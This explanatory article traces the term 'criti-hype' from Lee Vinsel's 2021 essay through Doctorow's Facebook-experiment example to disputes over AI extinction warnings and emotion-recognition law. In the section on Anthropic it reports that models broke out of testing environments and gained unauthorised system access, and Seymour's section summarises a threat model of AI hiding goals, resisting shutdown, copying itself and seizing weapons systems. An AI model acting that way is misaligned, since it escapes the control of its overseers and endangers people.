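# Lee Vinsel and the idea of "criti-hype"

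## What is criti-hype, and where did the term come from?

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that repeats, and so strengthens, its makers' claims about its power. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a February 2021 Medium essay called "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype". A typical example is the warning that social media companies can control their users' minds. Critics mean this as an attack, but it matches what the companies tell advertisers about how well their product works.

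Hype here means claims about a technology's power or future that go beyond the evidence and attract money or attention. Some scholars use the word more broadly. *Towards mapping and defining critical hype studies* (2026), a position paper meant to found a new academic field, treats hype as part of how research and innovation win funding and legitimacy, as well as exaggeration. The exaggeration is what matters for Vinsel's idea, because a critic who repeats a technology maker's claim is only reporting a fact if the claim is true.

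### Vinsel and "innovation-speak"

Vinsel works in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. According to New Books Network's *We Heart 90s History Trailer*, he is mainly interested in the relationship between government, business and technological change. His first book, *Moving Violations*, is about cars, experts and regulation in the United States.

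Before he wrote about criti-hype, Vinsel criticized what he calls "innovation-speak", the habit of treating innovation as the answer to nearly every social problem. In his 2017 talk *In the Name of Innovation*, which he staged as a twelve-step recovery meeting, he asked why the jargon survives when even the *Wall Street Journal* had long ago dismissed it as an empty buzzword. He answered that it is useful to many people. Technology executives use it to interest investors, university presidents use it to get federal research money, and political parties with no better idea use it to promise growth. He called it an intellectual lie to the degree that it draws attention to the new and away from things like maintenance, and a moral lie to the degree that it lets people pretend innovation alone will solve social problems. He also doubted that it worked on its own terms, since governments had been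 making innovation policy since the late 1970s without achieving staggering growth.

Vinsel and another historian of technology, Andrew Russell, turned this complaint into a book, *The Innovation Delusion* (2020). They argued that the pursuit of novelty deprives the maintenance modern life depends on of resources. They did not object to technology itself.

In this earlier work, the people who spread inflated claims are mostly boosters, who promote a technology and often have a stake in it. In 2021 Vinsel argued that some of the boosters' critics spread such claims too.

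### The argument of the 2021 essay

Doug Belshaw quotes the essay's central passages at length in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. The account below is based on his extracts and other published descriptions of the essay, not on the essay itself.

Boosters, such as entrepreneurs and start-ups' publicity offices, announce that AI, self-driving cars, genetic engineering, blockchain or some other technology will soon bring massive changes to society, and they dwell on the benefits. Vinsel's example of a booster is Elon Musk. A certain kind of critic then keeps the forecast but replaces the benefits with dangers. Vinsel writes that it is as if these critics took the start-ups' press releases and covered them "with hellscapes". Nobody has yet shown that the change is coming, but a reader who hears the forecast from both boosters and critics may well assume that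 someone has verified it.

Vinsel defines criti-hype as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics feed on hype because their alarm depends on inflated claims, and they feed it by spreading those claims to people who would never have believed a press release.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on US AI regulation, borrows the definition and gives a clear example. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon worried publicly that emotion recognition software could help governments identify dissidents in public places with great accuracy. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* objects that such a warning supports the makers' claim that their software can assess emotions at all, and could speed its spread into sectors where people have no protection from it. A critic who thought the software did not work would have warned about something else, such as police acting on its mistakes.

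The critics Vinsel targets include journalists and fringe writers, but in the passages Belshaw quotes he is harshest about academics. Since at least the 1990s, he writes, university researchers have won significant grants to study the social, political and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another. Many of them, though "certainly not all", repeated or even inflated the most dramatic promotional claims. He calls the worst offenders "the professional concern trolls of technoculture", a concern troll being someone who feigns worry. As in his analysis of innovation-speak, he looks at people's interests. Researchers have a reason to exaggerate, because a technology that will change everything makes a better grant proposal than one that will change a few things slightly. (He returned to researchers' choice of topics in a 2024 essay, which is summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain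 Is*.) Vinsel names no individual researcher and gives no count in the quoted passages, so "many" is his judgement from inside the field. *Efforts against stem cell hype stuck in the logic of overpromising?* examines a similar suspicion, that bioethicists, through their methods and their relationship to the science, help to keep up exaggerated expectations of stem cell research.

### Wishful worries

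The historian David Brock uses a related phrase, "wishful worries", for imagined problems that distract people from the "actual agonies" of the present. A reading list from SuperHi, an online school for design and coding, gives his three examples: what the right universal basic income will be when robots and AI do all the work, how people will fight boredom once biotechnology has made their lives dramatically longer, and what ethical dilemmas will follow when neurotechnology has turned some people into something like superheroes. These worries are wishful because people who have them take the technology's success for granted.

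SuperHi contrasts these worries with harms that have already happened, such as the overwork and low pay of people who moderate content and label training data, including Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour making ChatGPT less toxic. The line between the two groups is not fixed, though. SuperHi's list of genuine harms includes Chinese video game illustrators losing work to AI, even though automation is the subject of Brock's first wishful worry. SuperHi also cites a failed prediction by a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft that most of its cars would be autonomous by 2021. A forecast can be hype when someone makes it and still come true later, fully or in part, so anyone who uses either label has to judge the claim by the evidence available at the time and be willing to reassess it.

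Brock's "wishful worries" and Vinsel's "criti-hype" overlap but aren't the same. A wishful worry takes attention away from real victims. Calling a worry criti-hype adds the claim that it helps the technology's sellers.

### Doctorow's reading

Much of the word's early spread seems to be due to Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, who took it up almost at once in *Criti-Hype* (2021), a post on his blog, Pluralistic. He compares the phenomenon to a humblebrag, writing that a technologist who confesses to being an evil genius does so to claim the "genius" part.

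Doctorow gives three examples. AI scientists who announce that their work will soon cause mass unemployment seem to be confessing a sin, but they are overpromising. Critics of "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour, accept the advertising industry's boasts that it can change minds, and then warn that people will be enslaved by mind control. People who agonise over the "trolley problem" of self-driving cars, the question of whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone, assume that the cars will make reliable and finely graded judgements. Doctorow thinks unreliability is the more likely problem.

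The AI scientists do not quite fit the pattern in Vinsel's quoted passages, where an outsider picks up a booster's claim, because they are both the boosters and the alarmists. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, the page for a podcast episode with Vinsel, goes further and introduces criti-hype as the sort of doom people predict "when they're selling something". So from early on the word has covered two different accusations, that critics help an industry without meaning to and that an industry frightens people on purpose. Only the second would require evidence about motives to prove.

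Doctorow also criticised "metacritics", his word for those who criticise tech critics. He thinks many of them wrongly assume that technology is irrelevant, while the critics wrongly assume that it decides everything. Blockchain, for instance, adds something new to fraud and money laundering, but the old problems remain. His remedy is to find out what a given technology can and cannot do, which means nobody can dismiss a warning as criti-hype without first examining the technology.

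### Testing the charge: Facebook and the "mind-control ray"

Someone who calls a warning criti-hype is claiming that the makers overstate the technology's power, that the critic repeats the overstatement, and that the repetition helps the makers. Any of these three claims can be false while the others are true. Doctorow's best-known worked example, from April 2022, is useful for examining each claim separately because it includes numbers.

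In a speech at Stanford University, Barack Obama blamed "the algorithm" for the growth of conspiracy thinking. Doctorow replied in Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* that Obama was repeating the tech companies' own myth. He wrote that Google and Facebook charge advertisers a premium because they claim they can bypass people's critical faculties and steer their behavior. As evidence that they can't, he cited an experiment in which Facebook tried to get 61 million users to vote. By his account, it produced 280,000 extra votes, an effect of 0.39%, or 4.29 votes in an average precinct of 1,100 voters.

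Those figures do not fit together, since 280,000 is about 0.46% of 61 million. The original study, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012), explains why. It was a randomised trial on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million adult users saw a message at the top of their news feed that urged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and up to six profile pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures of friends, and about 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

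Turnout among people who saw the message with their friends' faces was 0.39 percentage points higher than among people who saw nothing. The standard error was 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly have been as small as 0.06 or as large as 0.7. The 280,000 votes are a different quantity. They are the researchers' estimate of how many people voted because a *close friend* had seen the message. For people who voted because they had seen it themselves, the estimate is only 60,000. Doctorow attached the percentage for one group to the head count for the other. (He also wrote that the experimenters had predicted these people would not vote. They made no such predictions, and simply compared groups that they had formed at random.)

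Even 60,000 looks odd at first, because 0.39% of 61 million is 238,000, the figure National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* gives as an illustration. The researchers were more cautious. They counted only users they could match to a voting record, scaled up the result because their records covered about 40% of registered voters, and assumed no effect on everyone else. That is roughly 0.0039 × 6.2 million ÷ 0.40, or about 60,000.

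The correct total is therefore 340,000 votes, which Bond and colleagues put at 0.14% of the voting-age population. By their turnout figures, it is also about 0.38% of the votes cast. Doctorow's figure of four votes per precinct is nearly right if his 1,100 voters are people who turn out. If they are all the adults in the precinct, the figure is between one and two.

Doctorow's two further arguments from the experiment hold up less well. He expected the effect to wear off with repetition, as it had with banner advertisements, the first of which drew clicks from 44% of viewers. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Such messages usually have less effect in presidential elections, because campaigns are already trying to reach every voter.

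| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in turnout among users who logged in | 0.39 points | 0.35 points |
| Extra votes from people who saw the message | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes from their close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Total | 340,000 | 270,000 |

The difference in the effect per person was not statistically significant. One repetition two years later does not support a quick decline, though it cannot rule out a slow one.

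He also argued that margins of 0.39% do not decide American elections. But much smaller margins sometimes do. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, less than 0.01% of the votes cast there. A message shown to everyone will bring out supporters of both sides, so the danger would be a company showing it only to one side's voters. That power would be real and worrying, but it would come from choosing the audience, not from any unusual ability to influence them. This is close to Doctorow's own view that surveillance helps advertisers find people but does little to convince them.

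The experiment is fairly strong evidence against the boast of mind control. The message without friends' faces had no measurable effect on voting. The effect spread from person to person only through close friendships, which made up 7% of friendships on Facebook and were likely to be between people who knew each other in person. This looks like ordinary social pressure, applied very weakly to a very large number of people. Two of the seven researchers worked at Facebook, so the team is unlikely to have wanted to make the company look weak. But the trial measured only whether people voted, not whom they voted for, what they bought or what they came to believe, and it can't settle how far recommendation systems draw people towards conspiracy theories.

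A product with a small effect can still be worth buying. The political scientist David Nickerson told National Geographic that a thousand such messages would yield about three votes, which at two cents a message is $6.67 per vote, and he thought that very good value. In the same article, the statistician Andrew Gelman was more sceptical of the tiny friend-to-friend effects ("That sounds like zero to me") and saw Facebook as one more advertising channel. Both views are compatible with a company that is profitable but cannot control people's minds. In *Blinded by the Hype*, Vinsel and Funk suggest judging hyped technologies by how customers and investors treat them. That test would not show whether Facebook's influence is exaggerated, because advertisers can be right to pay for something that does far less than the salesman claims.

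It is less clear whether Obama repeated the boast. According to Doctorow, Obama blamed the algorithm for radicalising people. He could have meant that the software overpowers people's judgement, which is the advertisers' myth, or only that it shows inflammatory material to people who are inclined to like it, which Doctorow more or less believes himself. Obama's claim is criti-hype only if he meant the first.

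There is even less evidence that the criticism helped anyone sell anything. Doctorow imagines Google adding "even Obama says so!" to its sales literature, but he cites no advertiser who bought more because a critic sounded frightened. He does cite Procter & Gamble, which cut $100 million a year of online advertising, saw no fall in sales, and so could judge for itself whether the ads worked.

Doctorow is more persuasive about a harm that does not depend on sales. He thinks the heads of these companies are mediocre monopolists, and that people turn to conspiracy theories after watching regulators fail them, as American drug regulators did over opioids. If he is right, the government should take away the companies' market power and repair the regulators. A public argument about mind control makes both less likely, because if the companies did have that power, the obvious response would be to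 tame them and put it to better use.

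## How did the term come to be used against AI doom warnings?

AI doom warnings are claims that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was one of the people who brought the word criti-hype into the argument about these warnings early in 2023. On 14 February, LeCun (2023) praised a talk by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about the backlash against technology companies, on how the media and the public swing between "hype and criti-hype". The next day, in a post that survives on the recommendation site Upcarta, he called Vinsel's essay excellent and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and feeds on the hype of the technology's advocates.

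LeCun's use of the term is close to Vinsel's but has a different emphasis. Vinsel objected to critics who help an industry by believing its claims about the power of its technology, whereas LeCun objects to warnings about dangers he calls imagined. LeCun, a senior scientist in the AI industry, helped bring the term into the AI debate. He also had a stake in that debate, since Meta built large AI models and would have been subject to any rules the alarm produced.

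### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training language models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The letter called on governments to impose a pause if the companies did not quickly agree to one. More than 1,000 people soon signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter asked whether people should automate every job, let machines spread propaganda, develop minds that might replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization".

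Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, replied almost immediately with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were among the main risks of AI, but objected that the letter covered a speculative version of each and passed over a version that was already hurting people.

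| Risk | What the letter's authors feared | What Narayanan and Kapoor thought more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Floods of machine-made propaganda | People trusting wrong answers, as when the news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles it had drafted with an automated tool |
| Work | The automation of all jobs | Companies using artists' work without payment or credit, and gaining power over workers |
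| Safety | Nonhuman minds that outsmart and replace people | Chatbots that leak private data, or that attackers can hijack |

They used the word criti-hype only about work. The letter's authors had written that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and for this they cited OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4. Much of the excitement around GPT-4's release came from its scores on human examinations, such as the American bar exam for lawyers and the licensing exam for doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a model's score on a test designed for people tells us little about how useful the model is in practice. (A bar exam covers a small part of a lawyer's job. It works for people because someone who passes can usually learn the rest, and nobody had shown that this held for GPT-4.)

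They therefore saw the whole pattern of criti-hype in the letter. OpenAI had overstated what its model could do, and the letter repeated the overstatement while criticising careless deployment. This repetition flattered the companies as "creators of otherworldly tools". The case is unusually clear because the letter's citation shows where the claim came from. With most warnings, anyone alleging criti-hype has to infer that the critic took the claim from the technology's makers.

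AI Snake Oil also describes how fear of propaganda benefits companies in a way unrelated to advertising, by giving them a reason to keep their models secret. OpenAI had cited this fear as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the letter to lead to more secrecy, which would make it harder for academics to help fix security flaws. They also thought containment, an idea taken from nuclear weapons and human cloning, could not work for something so easy to copy. A 4-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA already ran on a 2020 MacBook Air, and they put it in the same class as GPT-3. They wanted governments to use product safety and consumer protection law instead.

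They made a different argument about extinction. They accepted that people should think about AI's long-term effects, but thought "sci-fi worries" had taken attention and resources from present dangers. This argument is closer to David Brock's "wishful worries" than to criti-hype. They did say the letter exaggerated existential risk as well as capabilities, but the claim they singled out as criti-hype was about what AI could do in March 2023. Someone could reject that claim and still worry about later systems.

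### Vinsel on the letter

Vinsel gave his opinion of the letter in *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, a 2023 article for business leaders in *MIT Sloan Management Review*. He compared it with a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI would outdo the agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions combined. Vinsel wrote that the Future of Life Institute's view was bleaker but assumed an impact of similar size. He described boosters and critics as "united in promoting feverish visions of the future" that had lost touch with what businesses could reliably do with the tools they had. He had made the same argument in his 2021 essay, although the word "criti-hype" does not appear in the article.

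Vinsel distrusted both camps because such forecasts had a poor record. He drew on Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch's book *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019) for the point that technology bubbles depend on stories about the future, and added that the early stories are almost always wrong. One of his examples was a study in which researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania tried to predict how many jobs the new systems would affect. Gary Smith and Jeffrey Funk had pointed out that it relied on the same US Department of Labor database as a 2016 study by Oxford University and Deloitte, which had found it very probable that automation would eliminate many jobs by 2030. Seven years later, the trends did not seem to support that prediction.

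Vinsel advised managers to ask "What do we know?" and "What is the evidence?" before asking what a technology might lead to. He took several risks seriously in the article, including invented references, leaks of confidential data and worse working conditions. He argued there that the people making the largest claims, hopeful or frightened, had not supported them, but he did not argue that AI could never threaten humanity.

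In spring 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the *New York Times* that AI had "godlike powers" and could master humanity. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes Vinsel's reaction to the collaboration between Harris and Harari. He called them "two of the worst thinkers on new technologies" and complained that both "bloviate free of empirical inquiry". Vinsel had already criticised Harris for giving no evidence in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* that social media designers can make people think unwanted thoughts.

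Weiss-Blatt was more interested in motives. She divided the people spreading alarm into those who use it to sell a product and those whose product is the alarm itself. Altman was her example of the first group. He had described the bad outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us" and had called the transition to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) perhaps the most important and scary project in history. She considered this marketing, and quoted the journalist Brian Merchant's view that a company need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling fearsome power. In the second group she put Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued in *Time* for being willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

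Weiss-Blatt adapted her argument about Altman from an earlier one about Facebook. The journalist Joseph Bernstein had asked what could appeal more to an advertiser than a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt asked what could appeal more to investors and future employees than a machine that can become superintelligent. The change from advertisers to investors matters because Procter & Gamble could cut its online advertising and check whether sales fell, while an investor in a company that hopes to build superintelligence has no comparable test.

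She did not use the word criti-hype in the article, but Vice linked it to the same suspicion when introducing its podcast episode with Vinsel. In the introduction, the presenters, rather than Vinsel, describe criti-hype as "a kind of techno doomerism". They begin with an artificial general intelligence (an AI as capable as people in all areas) that launches nuclear weapons or turns everyone into paperclips.

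### Warnings from inside Anthropic

The charge became widespread again in September 2026, when the warnings came from people who built AI. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That summer both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

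Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, according to the summary of his argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He did not call the work a sham. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

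Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that he considered the current risks low, so his estimate was about future systems.

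Coxon seems to have expected sceptics to dismiss his warning as marketing. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely held these fears and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Fortune, sceptics had long suspected companies of advertising how dangerous their products were to make them seem all-powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both preparing to sell shares to the public.

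Many people on the left did not believe him, or thought his sincerity was beside the point. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that they called the alarm criti-hype and saw it as a distraction from surveillance, data theft and bad working conditions. He disputes the charge, and names the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna as perhaps its most vocal proponents. In *The AI Con* (2025), they present talk of existential risk as a scam and AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete.

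### Richard Seymour's argument

The British socialist author Richard Seymour made the most developed case that AI doom warnings are criti-hype in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). He first asks why an industry would tell the world that its product could wipe out humanity, then answers that this is what criti-hype means and quotes Vinsel's definition. In most of the rest of the article, he tries to show that the fear of extinction rests on a confusion about what AI is.

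Seymour first sets out the theory he opposes, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this theory, a machine can become very capable without acquiring good or intended goals. During training it may pick up an unintended goal, such as avoiding being switched off. It would then have a reason to hide that goal until it could act on it. Then it might copy itself to other computers, take over weapons laboratories or military systems, and hire people to carry out its plans.

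He objects to the word "goal", arguing that a large language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. In his view, it is a fixed mathematical function that has no inner life and runs only when someone uses it. Any goals it has are human purposes that its design passively reflects. Researchers may still find the word convenient, for example as a name for the loss function, the measure of error that training pushes towards zero. They may also adopt what philosophers call the intentional stance, treating a system as though it had beliefs and aims because doing so predicts its behaviour well.

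For Seymour, a "goal" of this kind is only a regularity that observers have noticed in the output, and it causes nothing. Bostrom's theory requires goals that are real causes, because the unintended goal has to give the machine further goals that serve it, namely preserving itself, preventing changes to its aims, improving its abilities and gathering resources. Seymour says criti-hype "exploits that slip" from a way of describing behaviour to a hidden power that drives it. The disagreement depends on whether a description that predicts a system's behaviour well can also identify something in the system that causes it.

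Seymour then concedes that Coxon and Hubinger probably believe everything they say. He writes that technology people have talked this way for years, and cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* on how Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, kept saying that AI could make humanity extinct. Fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Seymour also uses this history to explain why anyone would build something they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. In his account, they see the risk as a reason to build it, because if conscientious people don't build the technology with proper limits, worse people will build it without limits.

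On this account, a warning can be honest and still work as a sales pitch, because the speaker is telling the world that their work matters more than anything else and deserves enormous investment. The warning also draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. Seymour was less generous on X. Phillips reports that he dismissed AI risk there as something "techbros" had claimed for more than a decade "as a PR game". Even in the essay, he calls Hubinger's statement officially sanctioned, whereas Stanciuc describes it as unprompted.

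### Other replies to Coxon and Hubinger

Ioan Marc Jones, a freelance writer, uses the word more loosely than Seymour. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), written for the British campaign group Pull The Plug, he defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". He complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone. He takes Hubinger's answer to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and asserts there is no evidence of it.

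Jones also doubts the warnings because of the industry's record. Bill Gates predicted in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Musk said about fifteen years ago that people would walk on Mars within ten years. Those were promises, but Jones attributes failed promises and failed warnings to the same habit. He is nearly as angry with journalists, who in his view repeat round numbers such as 10% and seldom ask where they came from.

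Yet Jones calls the existential threat from AI "very real", by which he seems to mean serious dangers short of an apocalypse, such as rogue AI that builds biological weapons or attacks critical infrastructure. Exaggeration makes those dangers harder to believe in. When a company warns of a new catastrophe, he cannot tell whether the danger is real or the company is about to sell shares. When it asks for regulation, people suspect that it wants rules that will burden its rivals.

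Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, makes a similar argument in his own terms in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He compares Coxon's posts with the 2023 letter and notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment came between them. He allows that the risks may be real, but argues that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". It helps to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it to, because a machine that could end civilisation could presumably also handle office work such as answering email.

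The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx puts more weight on money. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that people should not trust the industry's account of where its technology is heading. Stories of escaping AI bring press coverage and impress investors. Marx considers the environmental damage the companies do a greater threat. The news site Zeteo published the essay as one side of a debate with the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the danger is real.

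### How the meaning changed

Jones's definition would have been an odd fit for the 2021 essay, where the critic is an outsider who seems to confirm the booster's forecast independently. A researcher who warns about their own company's product can't offer independent confirmation, but the warning still persuades because people rarely call their own work dangerous unless it is. Senator Bernie Sanders relied on this when he wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future.

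Vinsel's original meaning of criti-hype fits Sanders better than Coxon. Sanders is a politician outside the industry who took a claim about AI's power from people inside it and used it to argue for a ban on superintelligence. If the claim is inflated, he is repeating hype to attack the companies that benefit from it. The journalists Jones complains about, who pass the claim on without asking for evidence, also resemble the critics Vinsel described. But the articles that responded to Coxon and Hubinger mostly accused the insiders of criti-hype.

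The change was gradual, partly because the outsiders always had some ties to the industry. Musk, whom Vinsel used as his example of a booster, signed the pause letter. According to Techdirt, a $10 million donation from him had launched the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and his foundation supplied €3.5 million of its €4 million budget for 2021. Cory Doctorow had also applied the term to boastful AI scientists within days of Vinsel's essay. Phillips now defines criti-hype as criticism that wildly exaggerates a technology's power and so benefits the big companies. That definition covers criticism from a senator, a campaigner or a company's own staff.

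The people who make the charge against insiders also disagree about intent. Weiss-Blatt described a marketing strategy, and Jones's reference to the "use of" self-criticism suggests one too. The arguments in Seymour's essay and Serazio's article don't depend on such a strategy, only on evidence that warnings of extinction bring in money.

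## Does the charge apply to AI ethics and regulation too?

Critics of AI's present harms can repeat a seller's claims as easily as people who warn of extinction. Someone who warns that schools will use cameras to read children's feelings, for example, has accepted that cameras can read feelings. People who call extinction warnings criti-hype usually want critics to talk about present harms instead. But Vinsel's first targets included academics who studied the social side of new technologies, so the charge could apply to AI ethics from the start.

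Even a complaint about bias can have this effect. If a critic objects only that a program misreads Black faces more often than white ones, the obvious remedy is better training data, and the program stays on sale. People take it for granted that a system basically works and only needs to become fairer or safer, an assumption that Deborah Raji and colleagues call the "fallacy of AI functionality."

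### Systems that cannot work

*To Be, Or Not To Be?*, the 2024 paper on US regulation by Maanas Kumar Sharma of MIT, draws on Raji's work. It uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems sold to do something no AI could ever do. Its three examples are software that infers emotion or personality, software that predicts crime, and software that detects gender or sexuality.

The reasons for calling these tasks impossible differ. Sexuality is a real part of identity, but Sharma holds that nobody can read it from a face. Criminality isn't a valid human trait, so there is nothing to detect. Faception, an Israeli company, nevertheless claims it can tell from a picture of someone's face whether they are a terrorist, and advertises that "It's objective like blood testing". Crime prediction fits the definition less well, because crimes do happen at particular times and places, and a forecast of them can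 be better or worse. Sharma takes the examples from other researchers and does not defend each one.

Sharma lists three barriers to regulating such systems in the United States. The first is that Congress finds it hard to pass any law about technology. The second is the difficulty of convincing people that a task is impossible, because many researchers and companies treat the weak science behind emotion recognition as a problem they will eventually solve. The third is criti-hype, which makes the second worse because a campaigner who has warned how well the software works will find it hard to argue that it can't work.

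The paper's example, the warning about spotting dissidents, probably came from the human rights site OpenGlobalRights rather than Senator Jeff Merkley. The source Sharma cites for it has the same title as a Biometric Update news round-up, *Facial recognition deployments with lax regulation under scrutiny worldwide*, which credits the claim to OpenGlobalRights. Merkley appears in the same article because he spoke about surveillance drones, facial recognition cameras and phone scans at a hearing on China's repression of the Uyghurs. Those tools do roughly what their makers say, so warning about them isn't criti-hype.

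The OpenGlobalRights article fits Sharma's description much better. *How emotion recognition software strengthens dictatorships and threatens democracies* describes a hypothetical rally in Pyongyang where soldiers use cameras to identify "with certainty" who is only pretending to cheer. It then calls the technology "far from fiction".

### What each argument implies for the law

If legislators believe the Pyongyang story, they will assume the tool is accurate and try only to stop the wrong people from using it. Sharma imagines a ban on police using emotion recognition at protests. Companies could still sell it to employers and detectives, and could cite the ban as evidence that the technology works.

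If legislators believe the software fails, the problem is the product itself, whether it is used in an office or at a protest. Existing law might then be enough. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and selling software for a task it can never perform seems a good candidate. Employment regulators could ask whether a hiring tool predicts what it is supposed to predict, which is already a question in US discrimination law. But the FTC has no authority over police departments, and when Sharma wrote, it had warned companies about such false claims but had not yet acted against any of them. Someone would also have to prove that the software fails.

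The European Union's AI Act shows how the two arguments worked in practice. The first draft mostly required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an emotion recognition system. In February 2023, Vidushi Marda and Ella Jakubowska, who worked for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and European Digital Rights, called for a ban. They argued first that the technology doesn't work. In 2019, a group of experts had reviewed more than a thousand papers and found no reliable relationship between facial expressions and inner emotions. An American programme had trained airport officers to spot deception in travellers' faces, and even some of the officers weren't convinced by it.

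They also argued that the software would violate human dignity even if it worked, because it requires constant surveillance and sorts people by the most intimate part of their lives. People have no way to disprove a machine's reading of their feelings.

This second argument limits the charge of criti-hype, because a system that works well can still do harm. An accurate emotion detector in a job interview might be worse than a faulty one, since the applicant could not keep their emotions private. A critic can say this without helping the seller, as long as they make clear that they are only supposing the detector is accurate. Marda and Jakubowska made this clear, whereas OpenGlobalRights presented the accuracy as close to fact.

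Some harms don't depend on the technology's accuracy. ARTICLE 19's *Emotion recognition technology report* describes how people who know that a system is assessing their expressions may start to behave in ways they think will be rated acceptable. They only need to believe that it might work, so an exaggerated warning could directly cause this harm by persuading people that the cameras can detect what they really feel.

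The final Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, at work and in education. Its *Recital 44* explains the ban with both arguments, citing the systems' limited reliability and the power that employers have over workers and schools have over students. Neither argument fully explains what the law covers. It makes exceptions for medical and safety uses, which would be odd if legislators thought the software never worked. And if unequal power were the main concern, police and border guards would be among the first users banned. The European Parliament's earlier version did cover them, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the ban. Sharma attributes the narrower final version to political compromise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says the ban also seems to leave out software that infers people's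 intentions.

Campaigners had good reason to use both arguments. The Center for Data Innovation thinks most criticisms of emotion recognition are unsound, and a ban justified only by the technology's failure would be open to challenge whenever a company published better results. In its 2024 *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition Under EU AI Act*, the privacy group EPIC was more careful than Sharma, calling the goal "likely impossible". That claim is enough to put the burden of proof on the seller without requiring anyone to know what every future system will be able to do.

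### "Start where the pain is"

In an April 2024 essay, "Start Where the Pain Is", Vinsel complains that researchers can be right about whether a technology works and still be studying the wrong one. Neil Selwyn, who studies education technology at Monash University in Australia, describes the essay in a post republished by NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado. Vinsel criticises academics who denounce the injustices that technology causes but spend their research time on "barely existing" technologies, his term for inventions hardly anyone uses. New inventions are more interesting to write about and bring grants, citations and book contracts.

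Selwyn recognises the temptation in his own field, where he finds it easy to criticise emotion-detecting AI and brainwave-reading headbands that hardly any schools have taken up. During the pandemic, academics wrote a great deal about software that watches students during online exams. Selwyn agrees that it was egregious where universities used it, but most never did. He thinks many education technology firms develop the idea of a product to attract investment and don't really plan to build it at scale. Academics who give the idea sustained attention help to keep it alive, even when they describe it as a nightmare.

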